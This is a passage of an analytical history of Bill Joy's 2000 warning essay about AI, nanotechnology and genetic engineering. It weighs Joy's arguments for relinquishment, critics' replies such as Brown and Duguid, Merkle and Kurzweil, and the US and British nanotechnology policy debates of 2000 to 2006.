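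Joy argues much more briefly for the step from computing power to intelligence. He writes that the coming advances seem to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself is only a small step from there. He does not explain where the program would come from, and he admits that the machines he had designed clearly lacked the ability to think. He was more cautious in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), the October 1999 talk that he expanded into the essay. There he gave nearly the same figure for computing power but said only that people may well create AI that exceeds their own intelligence within the next century.

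McCarthy, by contrast, thought that only the ideas were missing. Both were partly right, since researchers did need new ideas, but the methods that worked improved greatly as companies gave them more computing power and data. Hardware therefore mattered much more than McCarthy thought. If forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are even roughly right, Joy's date will look accurate. It will still have been partly a lucky guess, because although he had reason to expect faster computers, he had little reason to expect them to think.

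Joy's most useful argument about AI does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he thought that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things, and that a future built on intelligent machines would probably turn out worse than its supporters imagined. This argument applies even if the machines have no hostile intentions.

### The atomic scientists

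Joy answers people who advise waiting with a history of the atomic bomb. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the work went on. When some of the physicists suggested stopping, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons from its founding. Joy suspects that momentum was the real reason, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after a calculation put the chance at three in a million. Some scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city, but within a month of the test the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

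Serious plans for control came afterwards. Oppenheimer worked on a report proposing that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations received the plan in June 1946 but never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy calls roughly 15 years too late.

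From this he concludes that people must do more of their thinking before they build. He adds that they may get less warning than in 1945, because the last step to the bomb was large and hard, while a breakthrough in self-replication could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal did. When colleagues told him that experts had already written about all this, he replied that knowing about a danger doesn't excuse failing to act on it.

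The history of the atomic bomb is a serious problem for McCarthy's premise that there will be enough time to make policy once people understand the technology. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested the bomb in July 1945. For most of those six and a half years, they understood in outline what they were trying to build, but the governments that knew most about it used the time to build the weapon in secret.

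But the history of the atomic bomb also creates a difficulty for Joy, because some scientists did think ahead. Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret before the war, and others asked for a demonstration of the bomb before it was used on a city. They thought of restraint in time but had no power over governments at war. A Pugwash conference in 1942 would have had to bring together scientists from enemy countries to discuss a secret project. The failure of late thinking, which Joy describes, doesn't show that earlier thinking would have succeeded. He did point out that in 2000 there was no war and no implacable enemy, which made restraint at least easier to imagine.

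### The odds of extinction

Joy quotes two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at at least 30%. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy remarks that neither estimate includes the many horrible outcomes short of extinction.

These figures support his case less than they seem to. Kurzweil's remark implies only that the risk is below 50%. Joy gives no period for Leslie's figure, which other writers usually quote as a risk over the next five centuries, or about 7% a century if the risk is steady. Leslie's book also covers many dangers besides Joy's three technologies. According to Joy's endnote, Leslie thought the risk substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument". Philosophers still dispute this argument, which holds that people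 should be reluctant to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and so should expect fewer humans to come after them. The physicists' figure of three in a million came from a calculation that other physicists could check, while Leslie and Kurzweil were giving their judgement.

The New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004) reports that Joy himself later put the probability of a "civilization-changing event" in the double digits, perhaps as high as 50%. That category is much wider than extinction, and his example was a pandemic.

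### Relinquishment

Joy first rejects two other responses, colonising space and building defences. Colonising space would abandon most of humanity, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objects that it might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He told Walker that a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before.

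Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not list which technologies or knowledge. For AI, people might have to give up faster chips, mobile robots or programs that learn, and each choice would have very different consequences. Joy designed processors himself, and expected chips to make the robots possible. He wrote that he would be morally obligated to stop his work if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day. He also thought that people would first have to agree on what they wanted, and only then might they understand what to relinquish.

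Joy's main example of relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because creating them would take enormous effort, and others could then easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. Joy hoped that nuclear disarmament could build on these treaties and make relinquishment a habit.

The example is weaker than Joy suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it, as Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a better record. But both treaties ban weapons and allow peaceful biology and chemistry, so neither is a precedent for giving up knowledge, which was the new part of Joy's proposal.

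Joy admits that verification would be hard, and says it gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. Inspectors could separate military from commercial nuclear technology reasonably well, and could measure radioactivity. His three technologies don't divide in this way, and companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He suggests new forms of protection for intellectual property but does not describe them. By his rule, AI would be among the hardest cases to verify, because the same chips can run a video game, a cancer study or a dangerous experiment.

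He also asks scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on those who break it, even if they suffer for it. He cites Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Such an oath needs no treaty and could start at once. But if knowledge alone lets one person cause a catastrophe, as Joy believes, the oath has to bind almost everyone, and no profession has achieved that.

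### Evidence and assumptions

It matters that Joy took most of the dangers he described from people who wanted the technologies. Moravec, Drexler and Kurzweil had all described serious risks in print while recommending the work that would create them. Joy is also right that limiting how much of a technology people make gives no protection once it can copy itself, and that companies have little to gain from publicising such dangers.

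Joy assumes that the technologies will work, that attackers will beat defenders, and that computing power will bring intelligence. His evidence is mainly the forecasts of the same three enthusiasts. He trusts their judgement about what is possible but not about what would follow. His formal claim is that if unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, people should re-examine their commitment to it. Few would deny this, but the essay gives much less support to the condition than to the conclusion. Joy also does not weigh the cures and cheaper goods that relinquishment would forgo, although he lists many such benefits himself. McCarthy would have objected to this omission. Kurzweil (2000) made a different objection in *Promise and Peril*, that the technologies were inevitable.

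### What Joy asked policymakers to do

Joy's essay gave legislators little to act on. His immediate hope was for a much larger discussion among people from many backgrounds. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences add them to its Pugwash work. He named no agency, law or budget, and offered no way for a government to tell when a technology had become too dangerous. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, noted that Joy offered little that was practical beyond relinquishment.

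Dixon also mentions a comparison between the essay and Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison does not favour Joy, because Einstein proposed work that an official could have started immediately. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help find money for experiments. But Einstein had the easier task, because he was asking a government to speed work up.

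Joy left solutions out of the essay on purpose. He told Reiss that including them would have made it less striking. He also said he wished more attention had gone to the short list of suggestions he published in the *Washington Post* soon afterwards. He had also written two book manuscripts but held both back, the second because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions. By then he wanted scientific communities to police themselves and did not think government should do it.

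His proposals became more specific in 2004. The New York Times reports that he wanted businesses to insure themselves against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and guilds of scientists to have authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. In remarks reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, Joy suggested that the genetic code of plague or flu might be made secret. A legislature could draft an insurance requirement. But in a note to the 2000 essay, Joy had quoted an argument that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, and no insurer could either. Insurance therefore suits limited disasters better than the extinction he had warned about.

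The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took up the subject in a series of meetings in 2000 and 2001, where participants discussed genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, according to its *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*. The group then concentrated on biotechnology. It identified three issues for possible further study, none of which concerned intelligent machines: deliberate misuse, accidents, and the religious and social effects of advances in fields such as genetics.

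## How scientists and engineers answered Joy, 2000 to 2006

Joy had asked for a much larger discussion, and one began within weeks. Most of the people who answered him were computer scientists, some of whom were working on the technologies he wanted to limit. Hardly any supported relinquishment, but they opposed it for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

### Would society adapt?

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, argued that Joy foresaw the technology but not the controls on it. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In the 1950s, they recalled, enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Both groups considered only the technology and missed the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours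 and treaties that then greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified food had met similar resistance within a single year, when Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers began boycotts.

They also complained that futurologists treat every step after the first as trivial. Joy goes quickly from molecules that copy themselves in a laboratory to a robot species, but a real technology would take many steps, and a court, a regulator or customers might stop it at any of them.

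This argument works best for technologies that need factories, licences and customers. A nuclear reactor is large, expensive and easy to find, while Joy was worried about things that a few people could make in private. People living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl became worried because of accidents, but Joy feared accidents that nobody would get the chance to learn from. He also told Walker that society would have to develop new institutions to control these technologies.

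Thomas Malthus predicted famine, and H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both men had alarmed people into action and so helped to prevent what they predicted. They saw Joy the same way and were grateful to him. They gave no evidence that anybody grew more food because of Malthus. The point also does little for their case, because if society adapts when somebody raises the alarm, it needs the alarm early.

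Brown and Duguid called worries about robots premature. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and would therefore lack common sense for a long time. They had identified the right obstacle, since today's programs became able to hold a conversation through learning. But they did not say what anyone should do once robots could learn. They thought useful nanotechnology systems were probably decades away too, but there they advised planners to consult the public early, because the makers of genetically modified crops had ignored people's concerns and made them hostile. Several governments later held such consultations on nanotechnology. Brown and Duguid did not explain why the same advice should not apply to robots.

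### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought nobody could make the judgement Joy was asking for. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that he and his colleagues built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The US Defense Department started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors would share machines instead of buying more. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. Dertouzos concluded that early assessments of inventions bear no relation to outcomes, and that people should wait to see whether the dangers are "supported by more than our imagination".

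Dertouzos's view is close to McCarthy's, but it is a worse argument for waiting. McCarthy expected people to learn about the consequences of policies as they learned how to build the machine. Dertouzos thought that people cannot judge such consequences even in hindsight, since they still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people cannot answer such a question after 50 years of use, there is little to gain by waiting.

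His examples also show less than he claimed. The Arpanet's builders did not predict what people would use it for, but they knew that it moved data between computers. Joy only needed to know what an engineered virus might do, and biologists could tell him that without predicting how genetic engineering would change society. If nobody can assess an invention early, its promised benefits are as doubtful as its dangers.

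John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, made a more careful version of the point at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, he said that predictions 30 years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. By this standard, Joy's fear of an engineered plague was better supported than his fear of robots, because scientists understood how infections spread but had no comparable theory of intelligence. Holland also objected that software had not improved at the pace of Moore's law, which weakened Joy's argument that growing computing power would lead to intelligence.

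Dertouzos wanted people to stay vigilant and be ready to stop research when danger was imminent. He did not say who would watch for the danger, or how a field with thousands of laboratories could stop at short notice.

### Would restraint weaken defence?

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who advised the Foresight Institute, argued that relinquishment would leave the technology to the worst people. In the institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that if relinquishment is 99.99% effective, the 0.01% who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology. Craig Kaplan's notes on the Stanford symposium, which appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), list his arguments that "bad guys" will get the technology anyway, that without research people do not know what they are talking about, and that technology can save lives.

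Hans Moravec reached the same conclusion from Joy's own premises. In a transcript of his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he says that because these technologies need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale, the possibility of stopping them is "essentially zero". This is a serious problem for Joy, because both a ban and his proposed oath would have to bind almost everyone. A ban that some people evaded would be good enough only if the technology were harder to misuse than Joy said.

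Joy could reply that a ban would delay the technology even if some groups evaded it. Merkle's figure equates one group working alone with 10,000 groups that learn from each other, but the lone group would have fewer results to copy, fewer suppliers and less money. Some states have acquired nuclear weapons despite the rules against their spread, but only nine states have them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

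Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the Foresight Institute's board, thought that limiting nanotechnology research to gain time could make things worse. The institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes his argument that dangerous uses may have an advantage while the technology is young, but that people can probably contain them once it matures. Limits on research would then lengthen the "window of vulnerability". This follows only if the limits slow defenders at least as much as attackers, and if defence eventually catches up.

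Merkle wanted researchers to find out whether nanotechnology favours offence, as nuclear weapons do, or defence, as castles did. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle answered, "I'm not sure." Slashdot's correspondent found the answer embarrassing. Some readers disagreed, and one pointed out that nature seems to have neither perfect immune systems nor microbes that always win.

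The answer was honest and consistent with Merkle's view that the question needs study. But states had been developing biological weapons for decades, and a well-informed technologist still could not tell which side they favoured. This suggests that researchers were unlikely to settle the same question for nanotechnology weapons before somebody could build them.

Defenders have to deal with every new virus, but they do not have to prevent every infection, so Joy's own answer, that defence has to be perfect, is too simple. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, preventing just over two-thirds of those infections is enough. Much therefore depends on how quickly people can detect a new disease and produce tests, drugs and vaccines.

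### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

In his rebuttal of October 2000, Ray Kurzweil called for ethical guidelines, responsible oversight and the relinquishment of particular designs. He distinguished this from giving up all technology, which was Kaczynski's programme, and from giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology. He thought that giving up a whole field would fail because miniaturisation in every industry leads to nanotechnology, and a ban would drive the work underground.

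His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that asked nanotechnologists not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another guideline would ban self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Merkle had proposed that such machines get their instructions from a secure central computer, so that operators could stop the copying. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More mentions a Drexler design for machines that soon stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature.

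These proposals let an inspector check whether a machine carried its own instructions, and they preserved most of the benefits. But they mainly prevent accidents. More conceded that they reduce the danger only "among those willing to play this game", and someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would leave the safety feature out. They also don't help with engineered viruses, because living things carry their own instructions.

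Against deliberate attacks, Kurzweil relied on defence. He took some comfort from computer viruses, because defenders had largely kept up with them and he expected people to respond much more seriously to anything lethal. The comparison leaves out how long a response takes. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while the fastest covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.

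Kurzweil offered no similar guideline for intelligent machines. His method depends on knowing how the machine is designed, and in 2000 nobody could say which feature an AI researcher ought to leave out. To that extent, McCarthy was right that policy had to wait until people knew more.

### The Stanford symposium

The symposium at which Merkle and Joy clashed was the most public of these exchanges. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the announcement for a free public event with audience participation in the last third. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and Holland were the main speakers. The panel also included Merkle; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; the astronomer Frank Drake, who led a search for extraterrestrial intelligence; and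 John Koza, who invented a way of evolving computer programs. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts the crowd at 700 to 800, more than the hall could hold.

Hofstadter admitted that he had invited no serious doubters, and had chosen the panellists partly because they all accepted that intelligent machines were possible eventually. The most immediate danger Joy described was an engineered plague, and his main example of relinquishment was an arms treaty, but the organisers billed nobody as an expert in infectious disease, arms control, law or government.

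Much of the afternoon had little to do with policy. Moravec spent most of his talk on robots for factories and homes, including a vacuum cleaner that would map the house by itself, and Drake talked about radio telescopes. Moravec did say that societies develop something like an immune system against dangers, as they had against dynamite. He accepted that an engineered disease might do considerable damage first, but expected that for every person who had created it, a thousand would work on fighting it. According to Kaplan's notes, Holland compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and recommended bodies to regulate the work and discuss its dangers. He thought it most important to avoid mistakes that people could not recover from. This was probably the best policy advice of the day, and it was close to Joy's view, although Joy thought the bodies that dealt with the atomic bomb had come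 too late.

The audience preferred the optimists. Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy stopped all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world, and people laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive and some caution was probably wise. A crowd surrounded Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards, so Davis (2000) was too harsh when he wrote in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* that people forgot Joy's warning the instant he finished speaking.

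The speakers disagreed about when intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-copying machines were. Slashdot's correspondent found Joy's talk extremely compelling but could not tell what form of restraint he wanted. A reader who had been there added that Joy asked for a show of hands on whether nanotechnology favoured offence or defence. About half the hall chose offence and about a third chose defence. Merkle then asked who thought the question needed more study, and over two-thirds raised their hands. The speakers and the audience had therefore found a question that most of them wanted answered, which Joy's essay had not achieved, but the meeting had no means of commissioning the work.

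### Who else responded

Sid Karin, who directed a US partnership that provided supercomputing for research, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but thought Joy had started an invaluable discussion. Karin argued that people who develop a technology have a professional duty to consider its social effects and to explain its benefits as well as its dangers. He added that scientists who left the subject to ethicists, politicians and patent attorneys would deserve what they got. On this view, engineers should join the debate even if they think a particular warning is wrong.

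Karin also asked why Joy had named only three technologies, when computing had already raised hard questions. Vets regularly put identity chips into pets, and he wondered whether parents should do the same to small children, and whether anyone should be able to locate everybody all the time. People could start work on those questions without a forecast of human-level AI. Within about a decade, millions of people were carrying phones that could report their position without implanted chips.

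In April 2001, a year after his essay, Joy said that the technology industry had barely responded. This was unfair to some individuals, since Xerox's chief scientist and the head of MIT's computer science laboratory had both published replies. But they had only given opinions, without committing their organisations to do anything differently. Religious groups were more willing to organise meetings. A press report posted to a mailing list as *Re: Bill Joy again* describes a forum on Joy's essay whose sponsors included Grace Cathedral, the Episcopal Diocese of California and a programme on science and religion at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

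### How Joy's proposal changed

Joy began to soften his proposal within months. At the Pop!Tech conference in Maine in the autumn of 2000, he compared the new technologies to giving every passenger on a plane a button that could crash it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000). But Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research* quotes a report of the same talk in which he said he was simply calling for a return to common sense. The report added that some people had misinterpreted him as wanting to ban some types of research, though that was close to what he had meant by relinquishment. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* records that by December 2003 he wanted to "give the good guys a head start", which was close to Reynolds's earlier argument against him.

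The attacks of 11 September 2001 also changed Joy's plans. In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a TED talk from early 2006, he said he had moved into a New York hotel room full of books about plague and nuclear explosions to write his own, and was there on the day of the attacks. Thousands of people then started writing about terrorism, and he eventually gave up the book. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in about 2005.

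In the talk he extended the compulsory insurance he had proposed in 2004. A company could sell a new drug without a regulator's approval if it convinced an actuary that the drug was safe. He also wanted scientists, engineers and businesspeople to be personally responsible for the consequences of their work. In *How much do we need to know?*, an interview for *New Scientist* (Huang, 2006), he said he expected dangerous products to become expensive and companies to withdraw the most expensive ones. At Stanford in 2000 he had mentioned strict liability for corporations only once, in passing.

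A fair premium for this insurance, before the insurer's costs, is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. If a laboratory's work has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the premium should be $1 million a year. A large drug company could pay that, but a small start-up might not be able to, so the premium would discourage some risky work. But insurers usually estimate such chances from past claims, and here they would have almost none. If the chance could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the fair premium could range from $100 million down to $10,000. Dertouzos's objection that people cannot assess consequences in advance is therefore a practical difficulty for this insurance, though experiments could narrow the range.

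Insurance would not restrain terrorists, who do not buy it, and by 2006 Joy was especially worried about individuals seeking revenge. He still wanted to keep the gene sequences of dangerous viruses away from them. In a real change from the essay, he now wanted better defences as well, because no limit would stop every crazy person. He still denied that more technology could solve the problem by itself.

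Joy was also helping to pay for defences against pandemics. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) reproduces his firm's announcement of a fund for disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs, to be invested over three years. Joy said the fund grew out of an article he and Kurzweil had written for the *New York Times* a few months earlier about the danger of publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. His partners became concerned, looked at how the world was preparing for a pandemic, and found many gaps.

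The article was a sign of progress. In December 2001, Joy and Kurzweil were still discussing the dangers before an audience, for the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001). Now they agreed about a specific genome, though scientists had already published it. Withholding one genome is relinquishment at the narrow level Kurzweil had recommended, but it also limits knowledge, as Joy had wanted.

Primack (2014) followed up on the fund in *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola*. A drug from BioCryst, the first company the fund backed, received emergency approval during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Another of its companies, Trius Therapeutics, developed antibiotics and sold for more than $700 million. Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund. Beth Seidenberg, a partner who helped manage the first, told Primack that poor returns were not the reason, and that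 the firm had decided against small specialised funds in general. The fund backed only companies whose technology was also useful without a pandemic. This made sense for investors, but such a fund will not pay for a defence that is useful only against a disaster that may never happen.

Its most lasting effect may have been on government. Seidenberg said she went to Washington once or twice a month to help create BARDA, a US agency that funds and buys treatments for health emergencies. In 2020 BARDA helped pay for the development of several covid-19 vaccines. Joy's share of the credit is probably small, because Seidenberg was describing her own role and bird flu had already alarmed many people in Washington. Still, this is the clearest case of his campaign contributing to an institution that later proved useful.

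By 2006, Joy's proposal was better than it had been in 2000. He now named information to restrict, firms to charge and products to fund, and a government could have tried parts of the plan. His critics deserve some credit, especially for the emphasis on defence and the narrower limits, but the attacks of 2001, bird flu and his new job probably mattered as much. He had also become less gloomy, and told Huang he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century.

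The improvement was almost entirely in biology. None of Joy's proposals in the TED talk was about intelligent machines. He expected a $1,000 computer to cost $10 by 2020, and he discussed this as an opportunity for education. Six years earlier, the growth of computing power had been his main reason to expect intelligent robots by 2030. He did not explain why he left the robots out of the talk.

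## Nanotechnology as a test of early public debate, 2000 to 2010

Nanotechnology was the only one of Joy's three technologies whose risks governments debated in an organised way before there was much of it to regulate. It is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on whether early debate helps, though nobody designed it as one and there is no control group. Drexler's followers used the word for his atom-by-atom assemblers, which nobody has built, while most scientists used it for materials and devices with parts between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as the particles in some sunscreens. People often switched between the two meanings without noticing.

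### The workshop of September 2000

In January 2000, two months before Joy's essay went on sale, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across US federal agencies. Its officials held a workshop on societal implications at the National Science Foundation on 28 and 29 September 2000. The resulting report was 280 pages long, according to Foresight Institute's *NSET releases report on societal implications of nanotechnology*.

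It dealt with Joy's fear mainly by denying that the machines were possible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, contributed a short piece saying that the fear of "nanobots" should not drive people away from the field. A year later, he argued in *Scientific American* that the machines would fail for chemical reasons: a nanobot's fingers would be too fat to fit around the atoms they were supposed to place, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and the two men argued in print until the end of 2003 without settling the question.

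Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who studied science policy at Columbia University, made a more useful contribution, with an argument that does not depend on whether nanobots are possible. They complained that hardly anyone tried to connect making new technology with responding to its effects. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and societal transformation* quotes their conclusion that people could either let the changes "surprise and overwhelm us" or be smart about preparing for them.

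Little research followed at first. In the 2001 fiscal year the National Science Foundation invited proposals on societal implications, received few and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences panel blamed the design of the competition, because social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same money, and the committees that reviewed proposals for research centres included no social scientists. By 2003 the foundation had begun to change its rules and was already supporting a centre at Rice University whose work covered environmental and social barriers to turning the research into products.

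### The hearing and the Act of 2003

The House Science Committee took up the subject on 9 April 2003, while considering a bill to put the initiative into law. Its staff summarised Joy's essay in a briefing printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). They wrote that many experts had dismissed his predictions as science fiction, but that the article "did energize a debate". They added that Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about swarms of intelligent nanobots, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public.

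The witnesses included Kurzweil; Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute; Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist whose centre studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment; and the political theorist Langdon Winner. Joy was not among them. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil expected a golden age in a couple of decades, when people would make almost any product for pennies a pound. Nobody can do this in 2026. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not share the fear of gray goo, but worried that the debate might turn into gray goo. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, contrasted science fiction with the "very real issues" of how very small particles might affect health and the environment.

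Winner (2003) recalled that he alone questioned why the government should fund nanotechnology rather than other national needs. His main suggestion was that panels of ordinary citizens should help assess the technology.

On 1 May the committee amended the bill. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, called nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) records that members accepted two of his amendments, one on the implications of "non-human intelligence" and one ordering a study of safe nanotechnology. They rejected his plan to reserve 5% of the money for societal and ethical research. They also voted down Eddie Bernice Johnson's proposal to require citizens' panels.

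The final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), took effect on 3 December. It requires the programme to ensure that people consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns during development, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also restored citizens' panels as one way of holding regular public discussions. The House had planned a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but the final law changed this to a study of "molecular self-assembly", a much more ordinary branch of chemistry.

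Joy had asked for restraint, but the Act placed no limits on research. Congress passed it to speed up the technology, with a duty to consider the consequences. It authorised almost $3.7 billion over four years, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could receive about $25 million, or less than 1%.

### What became of the clause on AI

Congress also ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies, which was done by the National Research Council, an adviser to the US government on science. Congress listed six topics, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), includes the list in its statement of task, but the study committee concentrated on health, safety and the environment. The committee wrote that ethical and social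 issues were "not a central issue" in its deliberations.

There is no sign that the clause ever led to a standard, a guideline or a research programme on AI that exceeds human capacity. The U.S. Code (2018), the official collection of federal laws, still contained it in the year OpenAI released its first GPT language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the Act's provisions have no expiry date, although the spending it authorised ended with the 2008 fiscal year. A federal programme therefore had a legal duty to consider superhuman AI for at least 15 years.

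The clause had some basis. Chips with nanoscale parts made modern AI possible, and Joy had expected intelligent robots because he expected faster chips. An official could have used the clause to commission a study of how much computing power AI would need and who could afford it. But the people responsible managed chemistry and materials research, and they had no deadline for this work after the first review and no AI budget of their own. McCarthy's objection would also have been reasonable, because a study in 2005 would have found few facts about superhuman AI, since even the leading AI researchers disagreed about how to build it.

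### How much of this was Joy's doing?

The staff briefing of April 2003 is the best documentary evidence of Joy's influence, because it credits him by name with starting an argument that members of Congress felt they had to address. An academic paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) also calls him perhaps the best representative of those who feared that nanotechnology could cause human extinction.

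Joy's influence on the contents of the law is an inference. The committee's report on the bill repeats, word for word, the sentence about people who advised caution that introduced Joy in the briefing, but follows it with a discussion of toxic particles instead of the briefing's description of his essay. The six topics of the one-time study look more like the Foresight Institute's agenda than like Joy's essay, because they include encryption and defensive technologies, and Foresight's president had just testified. NetFuture, an online newsletter on technology and society, links the citizens' panels to Winner and to the Loka Institute, which had campaigned for such panels for years.

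The Human Genome Project had funded studies of its ethical, legal and social implications since 1990, and the committee cited them as a precedent for research on nanotechnology's societal effects. The September 2000 workshop's influence on the law is easier to trace than Joy's. The Academy panel drew heavily on the workshop's results, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF and the Societal Dimensions of Nano-science and Technology*, and the House committee then relied on the panel. Joy probably made the subject more urgent and better known, but Congress might well have passed a similar section without him.

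Fear of a public backlash was at least as strong a motive. Several members mentioned genetically modified food, and the committee expected that considering risks early would make the public more willing to accept the products. Such fear can lead to funding for good research, but it also gives officials a reason to prefer reassuring answers.

### The British report and upstream engagement

In Britain, newspapers reported in April 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo, though he later said he had never used the expression. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, published in July 2004, the academies found no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible in the foreseeable future. Their discussion of safety focused mostly on manufactured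 nanoparticles and nanotubes. They recommended that regulators treat these as new substances even when the same chemical was already sold in larger pieces, and that factories handle them as if they were hazardous. They also advised against releasing free nanoparticles into the environment until more was known.

This was advice an official could follow. But according to the National Research Council, the government at first accepted the need for more research without planning how to do it, and did not list the research needs until December 2005. In 2007 the government's own Council for Science and Technology criticised it for spending so little on toxicology.

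The two academies also wanted the government to pay for public dialogue before people had taken sides. In 2004 James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the think tank Demos popularised the name "upstream engagement" for this approach, which involves the public in decisions about a technology while scientists are still researching it. It is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, and it matches the advice that Brown and Duguid had drawn from genetically modified crops in 2000. But people asked this early have little information, and whoever writes their briefing material can influence what they conclude.

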